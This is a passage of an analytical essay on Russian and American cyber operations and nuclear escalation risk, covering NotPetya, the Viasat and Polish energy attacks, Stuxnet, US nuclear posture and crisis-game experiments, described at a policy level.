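The Olympic attack may be better evidence of nuclear recklessness than NotPetya. Sandworm made its malware look like the work of North Korean hackers, six months after Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". If American or South Korean officials had believed the disguise, Russia could have worsened a confrontation between two other nuclear-armed states, which is the catalytic escalation that Johnson describes. The danger was probably small, because nobody was likely to go to war over a disrupted ceremony. But the officers who chose that disguise either did not consider the danger or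 accepted it.

A more convincing link between NotPetya and nuclear war is the risk of unintended escalation, which does not depend on Russia's temperament. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a cyber operation that seems harmless to the state behind it could set off a nuclear crisis. If the United States wrongly concluded during a conflict that Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might think Russia was trying to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly mentioned a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems. Self-spreading malware could cause the same alarm without anyone choosing the target. In a conventional war, it would raise Schram's n even if the government that released it was terrified of nuclear war.

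NotPetya did not come close to this, as far as anyone knows. It spread through ordinary Windows networks in peacetime, and militaries try to keep their warning systems separate from such networks. At Chernobyl, it still disabled safety equipment that the hackers had no obvious reason to attack. In a war, a notification like the one Russia gave before firing the Oreshnik would have been much less useful for something like NotPetya, because the GRU could not have told the Americans which networks the malware would reach.

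## Russian cyber operations since the 2022 invasion

Russian hackers have used many more wipers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 than before, but none has spread around the world as NotPetya did. If NotPetya came from a lasting willingness to harm bystanders, the war should have produced more attacks like it. The clearest case of large collateral damage came on the first day of the invasion. Since then, Russian hackers have also deliberately attacked civilian utilities in NATO countries.

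### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled thousands of Ukrainian modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army and government used some of these modems. The hackers got in through a badly configured VPN, reached the part of the network that manages the modems, and ordered them to overwrite their own memory. The hackers also used some modems to flood the network with traffic that day, according to *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT incident and implications for distributed communication environments*. The Record reported that American and EU officials believe the aim was to cut the communications of Ukraine's government and army.

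Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) counts several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in the legal database of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists affected users in Poland, Germany, Britain, France and the Czech Republic. The German manufacturer Enercon told The Stack that it had lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but the connections took weeks to restore.

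Unlike NotPetya, the Viasat attack could not spread beyond one company's customers, so its planners could have worked out beforehand which countries it would reach and roughly how many people it would disconnect. They evidently thought disrupting Ukrainian communications at the start of the invasion justified the disruption abroad. The attack is good evidence that Russia will accept foreign collateral damage for a military purpose, but other governments might make the same choice if the harm were temporary and the battle important enough.

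### Wipers that stayed put

Hours before the invasion, hackers released a wiper called HermeticWiper on hundreds of Ukrainian computers. ESET names 19 destructive programs or malware families that Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, has used since then. In 2025 ESET investigated more than ten Sandworm attacks with destructive malware, almost all in Ukraine.

Sandworm usually spreads wipers through an organisation's own administrative tools rather than with a worm. It breaks in, obtains full administrative rights and then uses Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing all of an organisation's computers, to run the wiper on them. In November 2025 it attacked a Ukrainian financial institution with the ZOV wiper. The script that distributed the wiper contained the names of the victim's domain and servers, so it would not have worked anywhere else.

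HermeticWiper came with a worm, HermeticWizard. ESET analysed the worm in 2022 and found that it tried to infect only computers with local network addresses. That summer Microsoft concluded that Russia had been careful to confine its wipers to particular Ukrainian networks.

This is weaker evidence of concern for bystanders than it seems, because hackers who already control a network don't need a worm, and a worm would attract attention. Restricting HermeticWizard to local addresses also would not have protected a single worldwide network like Maersk's. HermeticWiper probably stayed mostly in Ukraine because the hackers planted it in organisations they had chosen, not in tax software that foreign companies also used. Symantec, another security company, still found it at Ukrainian government contractors in Latvia and Lithuania.

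### Why there was no second NotPetya

Fear of drawing NATO into the war is the explanation for Russia's caution that bears most directly on escalation. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence. If a worm had crippled hospitals across the alliance in 2022, while NATO governments were deciding how much to help Ukraine, it would have been a greater provocation than NotPetya was in 2017. This explanation fits Russia's behaviour in the first months of the war better than its later attacks on utilities in NATO countries, although those attacks were small enough for governments to answer with sanctions.

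Bateman, a Carnegie analyst, argued in late 2022 that Russia lacked the capacity to sustain the burst of destructive attacks it launched in the first weeks of the invasion, because its hackers had used up access they had prepared in advance and the same units also had to gather intelligence. Maschmeyer's estimate that NotPetya took six months to develop makes this plausible. But Bateman's account explains 2022 better than the years since. Sandworm has kept building wipers and breaking into new networks, and four years is enough time to prepare another attack like NotPetya through a supplier's software.

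Defences have also improved. In April 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team stopped Industroyer2, malware that Sandworm meant to use against an energy company. Many companies have segmented their networks and patched the Windows flaws that NotPetya exploited. These defences might have made a similar worm fail, but they don't explain why Russia apparently never tried one. Security companies were watching Ukraine so closely that they would probably have found a failed attempt.

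Russia may simply have had better weapons available than cyberattacks. In 2017 it denied fighting in Ukraine, so a deniable weapon like NotPetya suited it. Since 2022 it has bombed power stations openly. In early December 2026, when Russian strikes had left Kyiv with long power cuts, pro-Russian hackers replaced the homepage of the city's electricity distributor with a propaganda image (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages*). This made it harder for residents to find out about the blackouts.

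The usefulness of missiles best explains why Russia did not launch a second NotPetya against Ukraine, and fear of NATO probably did more to protect other countries. The evidence can't separate these two explanations well. In the critical-risk formula, missiles reduce v, the gain from releasing a worm, while fear of NATO raises r, the chance of disaster. Two other possible explanations, better defences and Russia's lack of capacity, have nothing to do with the risk Russia would accept. A government with little use for a second NotPetya, or no means of producing one, would have behaved much the same whatever its escalation tolerance.

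### Volunteers and water pumps

Groups that present themselves as patriotic volunteers have carried out much of the recent sabotage outside Ukraine. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of them. One group, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, has links to the GRU and has claimed attacks on water systems in the United States and Poland. Some of its members thought the GRU gave them too little support, according to CISA, and in September 2024 they helped form Z-Pentest, which concentrates on industrial sabotage. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) describes targets in 20 NATO countries.

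The attacks need little skill. In December 2024 hackers cut the water pressure in the Danish village of Tureby to zero, leaving 450 homes without water. The next day the pressure surged and burst pipes. The control system's password was 1234. In 2024 hackers also shut off the refrigeration at a meat plant near Los Angeles, which spoiled more than 900 kilograms of meat and caused an ammonia leak that forced workers to evacuate. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers for opening a dam valve in April 2025. Water flowed out for about four hours, but nobody was hurt.

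In April 2026, Sweden disclosed a more serious attempt from 2025. Blackburn (2026), in *Sweden foiled pro-Russian cyberattack on thermal power plant in 2025, minister says*, reports that the hackers had links to Russian intelligence and wanted to disrupt a plant that supplies heating. The attack had no serious consequences. WPXI's *Sweden blames pro-Russian group for cyberattack last year on its energy infrastructure* notes that officials in Poland, Norway, Denmark and Latvia had already warned of Russian attacks on infrastructure.

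These groups are convenient for Russia because it can deny controlling them, and the denial may be partly true. A GRU officer who helps volunteers break into a control system can't be sure they will stop where the officer would. The damage has been slight so far, but partly by luck, since an ammonia leak can kill people.

### The attack on Poland's energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers wanted only to destroy and did not ask for a ransom.

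At the wind and solar farms, the attackers wrecked the equipment that lets grid operators monitor and control each site remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heat plant, they tried to run a wiper, now called DynoWiper, but security software blocked it. ESET found that they changed the program and tried again twice on the same day, probably without success.

The hackers also attacked a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They stopped its steam turbine and water treatment and changed the controllers' passwords to lock the staff out. The staff restored the systems before any customer lost heat. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the staff first blamed a maintenance contractor, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The hackers had entered through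 a wind farm, crossed a private mobile network that grid operators used, and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the two sites had no direct relationship apart from that network.

According to CERT Polska's analysis, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. A Polish minister nevertheless said the country had come very close to a blackout, and the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure seems to come from the number of customers of the large heat plant, who could have lost their heating in midwinter. This would have been dangerous, and somebody in Russia was prepared to let it happen in a NATO country.

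### FSB or GRU?

Two security companies initially blamed the GRU for the cyberattack on Poland's power grid. ESET attributed the DynoWiper malware to the GRU's Sandworm group with medium confidence, because Sandworm often attacks energy companies and spreads wipers through Group Policy, and because DynoWiper resembled the ZOV wiper. Dragos blamed a group it calls Electrum, also with medium confidence, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-affiliated Electrum hackers linked to cyberattack on Polish power grid*.

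CERT Polska found the similarities in the code too general to prove anything. It also found that the servers and hijacked routers the hackers used largely matched the network of a different group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra. Western governments link that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16 for the attack. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that Putin had dismissed such accusations as baseless in June.

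The FSB attribution is more convincing, since several governments endorsed it after months of work and presumably had intelligence that the companies lacked. ESET also acknowledged that another group might have broken in and handed over to Sandworm, as one did in Ukraine in 2025. That would reconcile much of the evidence.

Which service carried out the attack affects what can be inferred about Russia. NotPetya could have been the recklessness of one GRU unit, but Static Tundra was known for spying on energy companies, and this was the first publicly described destructive attack that investigators had linked to it. If the FSB is now sabotaging heating plants too, then either the Kremlin probably ordered it or the services generally understand that such attacks are acceptable. Western governments still responded mildly. On the day they blamed the FSB, Britain and the EU announced sanctions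 on GRU officers, criminal hackers and propagandists, but identified none of them as FSB officers.

### Sabotage in autumn 2026

Russia's record has made it the first suspect when systems fail. In October 2026, hackers sabotaged refrigeration at shops in several European countries. As speculation about Russia grew, the Kremlin denied involvement on 5 November (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Denies It’s Behind Freezer Attacks at European Supermarkets*, 2026). Four days later, France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attacks on about 700 French shops, which had caused at least 15 fires (Martin, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, 2026). Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) notes that investigators have linked only three of the incidents in a European industry group's tally to a culprit.

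Physical sabotage has been more dangerous than any of the hacking. By the end of 2025, the Associated Press had counted about 145 incidents of sabotage and other disruption in Europe that Western officials blamed on Russia or its allies. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at depots in Germany, Britain and Poland, and could have brought down a cargo aircraft.

### What AI has added

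LameHug is the best-known Russian malware that uses AI. Ukraine's computer emergency team described it in July 2025 and attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, another GRU group. The hackers emailed it to Ukrainian officials in attachments that seemed to come from a ministry. When a victim opened the file, the program sent prewritten prompts over the internet to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open Chinese language model. The prompts asked for Windows commands that would list the computer's hardware, programs and network connections and copy documents from common folders. The program ran whatever commands came back and sent the results to the hackers.

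The model's contribution was small. It did not choose the victims or decide what to steal, and any competent programmer could have written those commands into the program. Leaving them out gave antivirus software less to recognise, but made LameHug dependent on an outside service that could cut it off.

AI also probably wrote much of LazyWiper, the program that the hackers used against the Polish manufacturer. CERT Polska noticed comments in the code that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The code overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this was much slower than overwriting the whole file. Using AI still helped the hackers, because the code had no distinctive style that investigators could use to identify them. In Poland, investigators still had evidence from the servers and routers, but losing one kind of evidence makes a government more likely to blame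 the wrong state in a crisis.

Both programs date from 2025, and language models have become much better at hacking since then. The programs show that Russian services adopt the technology early, even when it barely helps them.

### Collateral and deliberate damage

The claim that Russia tolerates more collateral damage than other states rests mainly on the NotPetya and Viasat attacks. Russia launches so many destructive attacks that it has had more chances than most governments to hit bystanders by mistake, yet it has seldom done so on a large scale since the first day of the invasion. Its hackers can confine a wiper when they want to, so NotPetya looks more like a choice made in particular circumstances than a habit.

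The attacks on Danish villagers and customers of Polish heating plants were deliberate, which makes them harder to excuse than harm that spilled over from an attack on someone else. Russia's leaders may allow such attacks because they are willing to run risks with NATO, or because they have learned from sanctions that the risk is small. Russia isn't alone in being willing to harm foreign civilians, since Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, sabotaged hundreds of shops in a country that has them. But Russia stands out for how long it has kept up such attacks, and for supporting volunteers it may not be able to restrain.

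## The United States

American officials called NotPetya reckless, but the United States also accepts escalation risk. It keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first, its hackers have wrecked machinery in another country, and in 1962 it took one of the largest known risks of nuclear war.

### Refusing the pledge

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. During the Cold War it threatened first use because NATO expected to lose a conventional war against the Soviet army. NATO no longer has that weakness, but American allies in Europe and Asia still count on the threat to deter attacks by Russia, China and North Korea.

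Several administrations since 1994 have published a Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy and plans. In 2010 Barack Obama's administration limited nuclear use to "extreme circumstances" but would not declare that the "sole purpose" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, officials could still imagine a few cases in which the weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack.

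Under Trump's first administration, the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said the extreme circumstances in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples are attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States and its allies, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems or the sensors that warn of attack. The department also said it would keep some ambiguity about what might lead to a nuclear response.

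Joe Biden favoured a sole-purpose declaration as a candidate, but allies pressed him not to make one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. His 2022 review rejected both sole purpose and no first use on the grounds that they carried an "unacceptable level of risk", the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. It dropped the 2018 examples but kept the underlying policy. Nuclear weapons still deter "high consequence attacks of a strategic nature using non-nuclear means", according to the Department of Defense's fact sheet on the review, *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022).

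Trump's second administration has kept the declared nuclear policy but wants to change the arsenal. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no formal posture review and thought the 2018 policy "very good" (*U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026). He is instead running a less formal "nuclear strategy review", and in August he and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, previewed its results. They confirmed that the declared policy would stay the same but said the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use, which probably means more tactical weapons (*DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, Liang, 2026). Colby wants options that a president might choose, because a president might refuse to order a huge strike over a regional war.

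Correll argued that more tactical nuclear weapons would make adversaries less likely to use their own. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, told the Pentagon in November that weapons that leaders see as more usable make nuclear war more likely. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction". If China's interest in low-yield warheads suggests that it might use nuclear threats to coerce its neighbours, Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion about the United States, especially since Colby co-wrote a 2022 report that recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories.

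The review may also reduce one source of danger. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on *damage limitation*, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. China's fear of that ability is a large part of Zhang's explanation for its buildup.

### Does a cyberattack count?

A draft of the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review leaked that January. Lewis, in *“WannaCry” About Trump’s Nuclear Posture Review?*, quotes a passage from the draft about deterring attacks on American nuclear command systems "in space and cyber space". The administration deleted that phrase from the final version. Lewis thinks the deletion obscured the passage's meaning but did not change it.

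Officials then gave slightly different answers on whether a cyberattack could prompt a nuclear response. General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, said "We never said 'cyber'", but accepted that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that killed many people or interfered with nuclear command (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaked NPR Draft Misinterpreted on Nuclear Response to Cyber, Selva Says* (2018)). Asked at the launch of the review, John Rood, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the context would matter and that the response to a strategic attack might "perhaps" include nuclear weapons (Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018)). The State Department gave the clearest answer two years later, when Ford (2020), in *International Security in Cyberspace*, wrote that a cyberattack "most certainly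 could" qualify as a strategic attack if its physical effects matched those of a significant conventional attack.

A cyberattack can therefore count if it is destructive enough. It is uncertain whether a quiet intrusion into a warning system would count if it broke nothing. Ford's test seems to exclude it, but the 2018 list of examples includes attacks on warning systems without requiring physical damage.

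### The case for ambiguity, and the case against

An adversary at war with the United States might want to disable the satellites that detect missile launches, since they also help American forces shoot down conventional missiles. If the United States had credibly promised never to use nuclear weapons first, the adversary could expect a conventional response at worst. If the adversary values disabling the satellites at 5 and a nuclear war at −1000, a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear response has an expected value of −10, which outweighs the gain. The threat therefore doesn't have to be very believable to work. Being vague about what would trigger a nuclear response also stops adversaries from planning attacks just below a published threshold. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) supports keeping both the ambiguity and the option of first use.

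But the threat deters only people who know they are attacking a nuclear system and expect the United States to identify them. Spies usually expect to go unnoticed, and the operator of a worm may not know which systems it has infected.

Identifying the attacker is also difficult. Acton warned in 2020 that a state in a confrontation might blame its opponent for a third party's cyber operation. In an invented example, American officials find an intruder in a warning network during a crisis with China and initially put the chance that it is Chinese at 70 per cent. They then find technical evidence pointing to China, of a kind that turns up 90 per cent of the time when China is responsible and 40 per cent of the time when somebody else is. This evidence raises the probability to 84 per cent. If half of China's intrusions into such networks are only spying, the chance that this is a Chinese attack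 is 42 per cent. Evidence can point to the wrong country because attackers can imitate others, as Sandworm did with North Korean hackers at the 2018 Olympics.

No president is likely to start a nuclear war on evidence like that. A president might raise the alert level, though, and Chinese leaders who knew nothing about the intrusion would have to guess why. The United States keeps part of its nuclear force on alert every day and can launch it promptly. Its warning systems have also produced false alarms without any intrusion. In November 1979 a training simulation appeared on American warning computers as a real Soviet attack, and the following June a faulty chip produced more false reports. Officers checked other sensors and found no missiles. Tampering with those sensors would have made that check less reliable.

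Lewis also warns that after a successful attack on the command system, a president might not know which nuclear forces still worked. He expected other states to copy the American policy. A Carnegie Endowment commentary from January 2018 made the same prediction and argued that a state with superior conventional and cyber forces should want to raise the nuclear threshold. Russia in 2020 and North Korea in 2022 published similar threats to protect their own nuclear forces. Both had their own reasons, so the similarity doesn't show that they copied the American policy, but it makes American objections to their policies less persuasive. Weiner (2021), in *The U.S. says it can answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons*, calls the American position lunacy.

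The ambiguity probably matters less than either side claims, because any government that deliberately hacked a rival's nuclear command systems would already fear a violent response, whatever the rival had declared. The wording has more effect on how American officials would interpret an intrusion, since it establishes in advance that one could be a reason for nuclear war.

### The Cuban blockade

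On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. His military chiefs wanted air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. He announced it on 22 October and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war. Two days later the air force put its nuclear bombers and missiles one step below readiness for nuclear war.

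The blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. It was brinkmanship in Schelling's sense, because each day it lasted brought some chance of a clash at sea that neither government wanted. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to decide how long to keep running that risk.

Kennedy faced more danger in the Cuban missile crisis than he knew. More than 40,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba, over twice the American estimate, and American intelligence did not discover that they had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads to use against an invasion. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it.

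The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from allied territory. Cimbala (2022) writes in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* that Kennedy and his advisers had realised that humiliating Khrushchev would make a settlement harder.

The Cuban missile crisis is unusual because the leader's own estimate of the risk is on record. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote in 1965 that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he meant nuclear war, his critical risk was at least a third. With v = 10 and D = 1000, he would have had to see conceding as a loss of about 327, a third of the loss from a catastrophe. That is hard to believe, even though he feared the consequences for Berlin and for his presidency. He may have meant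 any war, including a conventional one, or have spoken loosely after the event. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later guessed that the nuclear risk might have been as high as 1 in 100. A leader who believed that could have ordered the blockade with a critical risk of about 3 per cent, the figure for the first leader in the formula's original example. The blockade is therefore consistent with either a reckless president or a fairly cautious one.

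### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company found a worm, later named Stuxnet, on a customer's computers in Iran. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

Stuxnet spread through USB sticks and Windows flaws, but it did nothing except copy itself until it found certain Siemens industrial controllers connected to motor-speed regulators from two specified manufacturers, with the motors running at unusually high speeds. It then made the motors run too fast and then too slowly, and hid the changes from the plant's operators. Its developers limited each infected USB stick to infecting three computers and set the worm to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

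Stuxnet spread beyond its target, Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran. Natanz's control computers had no internet connection, so the attackers apparently released the worm at Iranian companies whose staff might carry it into the plant. Some spread was therefore part of the plan, though the New York Times reported that American officials had not expected it to go as far as it did. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Owners of infected computers elsewhere had to clean them, but nobody has found that it damaged machinery anywhere else.

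Stuxnet checked that it had reached its target before doing damage, whereas NotPetya did almost the opposite, even though its developers had collected registration numbers that would have let them pick out their victims. The comparison shows that a self-spreading program can leave bystanders mostly unharmed if it makes such a check. Building one takes detailed intelligence about the target and a lot of time, as Maschmeyer's trade-off would predict. Stuxnet took years to develop, compared with about six months for NotPetya.

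The influence of lawyers may partly explain the difference. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, and Stuxnet's restrictions look like an attempt to comply. Richard Clarke, a former White House security official, said it seemed as if a team of Washington lawyers had supervised the writing of the code. He was guessing from the code itself, since no government has published a legal review of Stuxnet.

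Stuxnet's careful design protected bystanders much better than it protected the United States from escalation. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber operations, reports that the international lawyers who worked on it agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was a use of force. No government called NotPetya one. Iranian hackers later attacked the websites of American banks and erased data from about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and many analysts regard these attacks as partly a response to Stuxnet.

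### Hacking alongside air strikes

The United States has become more open about its cyber operations. Trinkunas and Lin report that it has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in the June 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and in the January 2026 operation in Venezuela, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Officials gave few details, though Trump said American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites the 2026 war against Iran as another case in which hacking supported a military attack.

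If hackers did cut the power in Caracas, the United States carried out a small attack on civilian infrastructure, a type of attack that its own 2018 review lists among possible grounds for a nuclear response. Officials could answer that the review covers only "significant" attacks, and that a short blackout is not a national catastrophe. Cutting the power would also be much the same choice that Russia made in attacking Viasat. In both Iran and Venezuela, the hacking probably added little to the risk of escalation, because the bombs were a much greater provocation.

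### AI agents and private hackers

In a cyber strategy published on 6 March 2026, the White House promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" (AI that carries out tasks by itself) to defend networks and disrupt those of adversaries. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that make it possible to use their models on classified systems. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations.

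That summer Trump also signed a memorandum that allows approved private companies to spy on and attack foreign criminal hacking groups under federal supervision. Companies may not carry out operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force. The memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, but companies may treat a group as a criminal target unless intelligence agencies can clearly show such a connection.

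This rule is risky with Russia because Russian intelligence supports some hacking groups without fully controlling them. A group like the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn might qualify as a target if it also committed crimes for money, and an American company that attacked it could run into GRU officers using the same servers. The GRU would then have to decide whether the company was acting for Washington. Federal supervision gives the United States more control over its contractors than Russia seems to have over its volunteers, but it also makes responsibility harder to deny. Just Security notes that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents.

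The administration is stricter about nuclear weapons themselves. In a May 2026 report to other governments, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all decisions to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. The promise covers American launch decisions, so it would not prevent an American AI agent from accidentally entering a Russian or Chinese command network.

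### Who is on the other side

The United States has taken more care than Russia to avoid harming bystanders, but it has carried out its most destructive known cyber operations against Iran and Venezuela, which have no nuclear weapons. This could mean that American leaders have a low tolerance for nuclear risk and choose their targets accordingly. Or the United States, like other strong states, may simply fight weaker ones more often.

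The United States' reported operations against nuclear-armed states are better evidence of the escalation risk it accepts. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, hoping to make test launches fail. In 2019 the paper reported that American hackers had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, much as Volt Typhoon later did in American utilities. Trump denied the second report. If both are accurate, American leaders have approved the kinds of intrusion they call dangerous when rivals carry them out, and in North Korea's case they targeted the missiles that would carry its nuclear weapons.

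The United States therefore seems to accept risk in different areas from its rivals, but there is little evidence that it accepts less risk overall. It seldom makes explicit nuclear threats, partly because its conventional forces usually give it enough leverage without them. That could change if it were losing a war over Taiwan, a scenario for which some American strategists want more tactical nuclear weapons.

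## Experiments with human and AI players

As far as anyone knows, no leader has had to respond to a cyberattack on a nuclear command system. Researchers have therefore asked officers, students, members of the public, members of parliament and language models how they would respond. Unlike historical crises, experiments let researchers assign people to groups at random. The groups should then be about equally bold on average, so a large difference in behaviour probably comes from whatever the researchers changed.

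### A weapon against nuclear command

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, a neighbour with equal forces stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the region as its own. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

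Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit against the neighbour's NC3 systems. It would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though nobody knew for how long. Other teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of exploit against them. The remaining teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
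| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

Many scholars had expected vulnerable teams to fire first, before they lost the ability to fire. None of the teams with only a vulnerability did so. Judging by the percentages, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. The gap between teams with and without the exploit is harder to explain that way. If half the teams had the exploit and it made no difference, all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have had it about once in 500 tries.

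The exploit also encouraged *counterforce* plans, which aim to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote such plans, and all but four included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Nineteen combined the cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes. One team planned to disable the neighbour's command system, bomb its nuclear weapons, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

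Players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. The researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, hedged language, but players tended to emphasise the exploit and downplay the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario. Many players also thought a cyberattack was less escalatory because it was covert and the neighbour might not be able to trace it.

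The groups should have had about the same tolerance for risk, yet their use of nuclear weapons ranged from none to about a fifth. In the critical-risk formula, a team that believes its neighbour cannot fire back will lower its estimate of r, the chance of disaster. A leader could therefore look reckless because of an overconfident briefing from the hackers.

Vulnerability mostly made teams cautious. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had led to nuclear restraint. But some held back because they doubted their weapons would work, and that restraint would disappear once engineers fixed the flaw.

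Other teams tried to get around the vulnerability by giving up control. Some planned to automate nuclear launch. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about it. North Korea's 2022 law contains much the same threat. Nobody played the neighbour, so the game could not show what would happen if one of those commanders mistook a fault for an attack.

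The researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be. A single cyberattack could disable a whole arsenal only if the command system was highly centralised and had few backups. Schneider (2026) has since argued that centralised hubs can encourage deliberate escalation because they are tempting targets, while complex networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make inadvertent or accidental nuclear use more likely. This complicates the 2023 study's advice to add nodes and pathways between them to make attackers less confident, because doing so would also make the network more complex.

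### Cyberattacks and physical attacks

The players' belief that cyberattacks are less escalatory has some support. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that caused similar damage by different means. People were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one. American officials claim to judge attacks by their effects, as in Ford's test of whether a cyberattack does as much physical harm as a significant conventional attack, but the public seems to care about the means as well.

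Other surveys had similar results. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, described a survey experiment with 800 people recruited online, in which 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred more escalatory options. Sukin asked Americans about strikes that varied at random in weapon type, expected civilian deaths and effectiveness. Expected deaths influenced respondents most, but respondents preferred cyberattacks to conventional strikes when expected deaths and effectiveness were the same.

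The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) summarises an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, in which the response Americans supported to a cyberattack depended a great deal on how much damage it did and who had launched it. This is compatible with Kreps and Schneider's result, because people can react more strongly to worse cyberattacks and still react less strongly than they would to a bomb.

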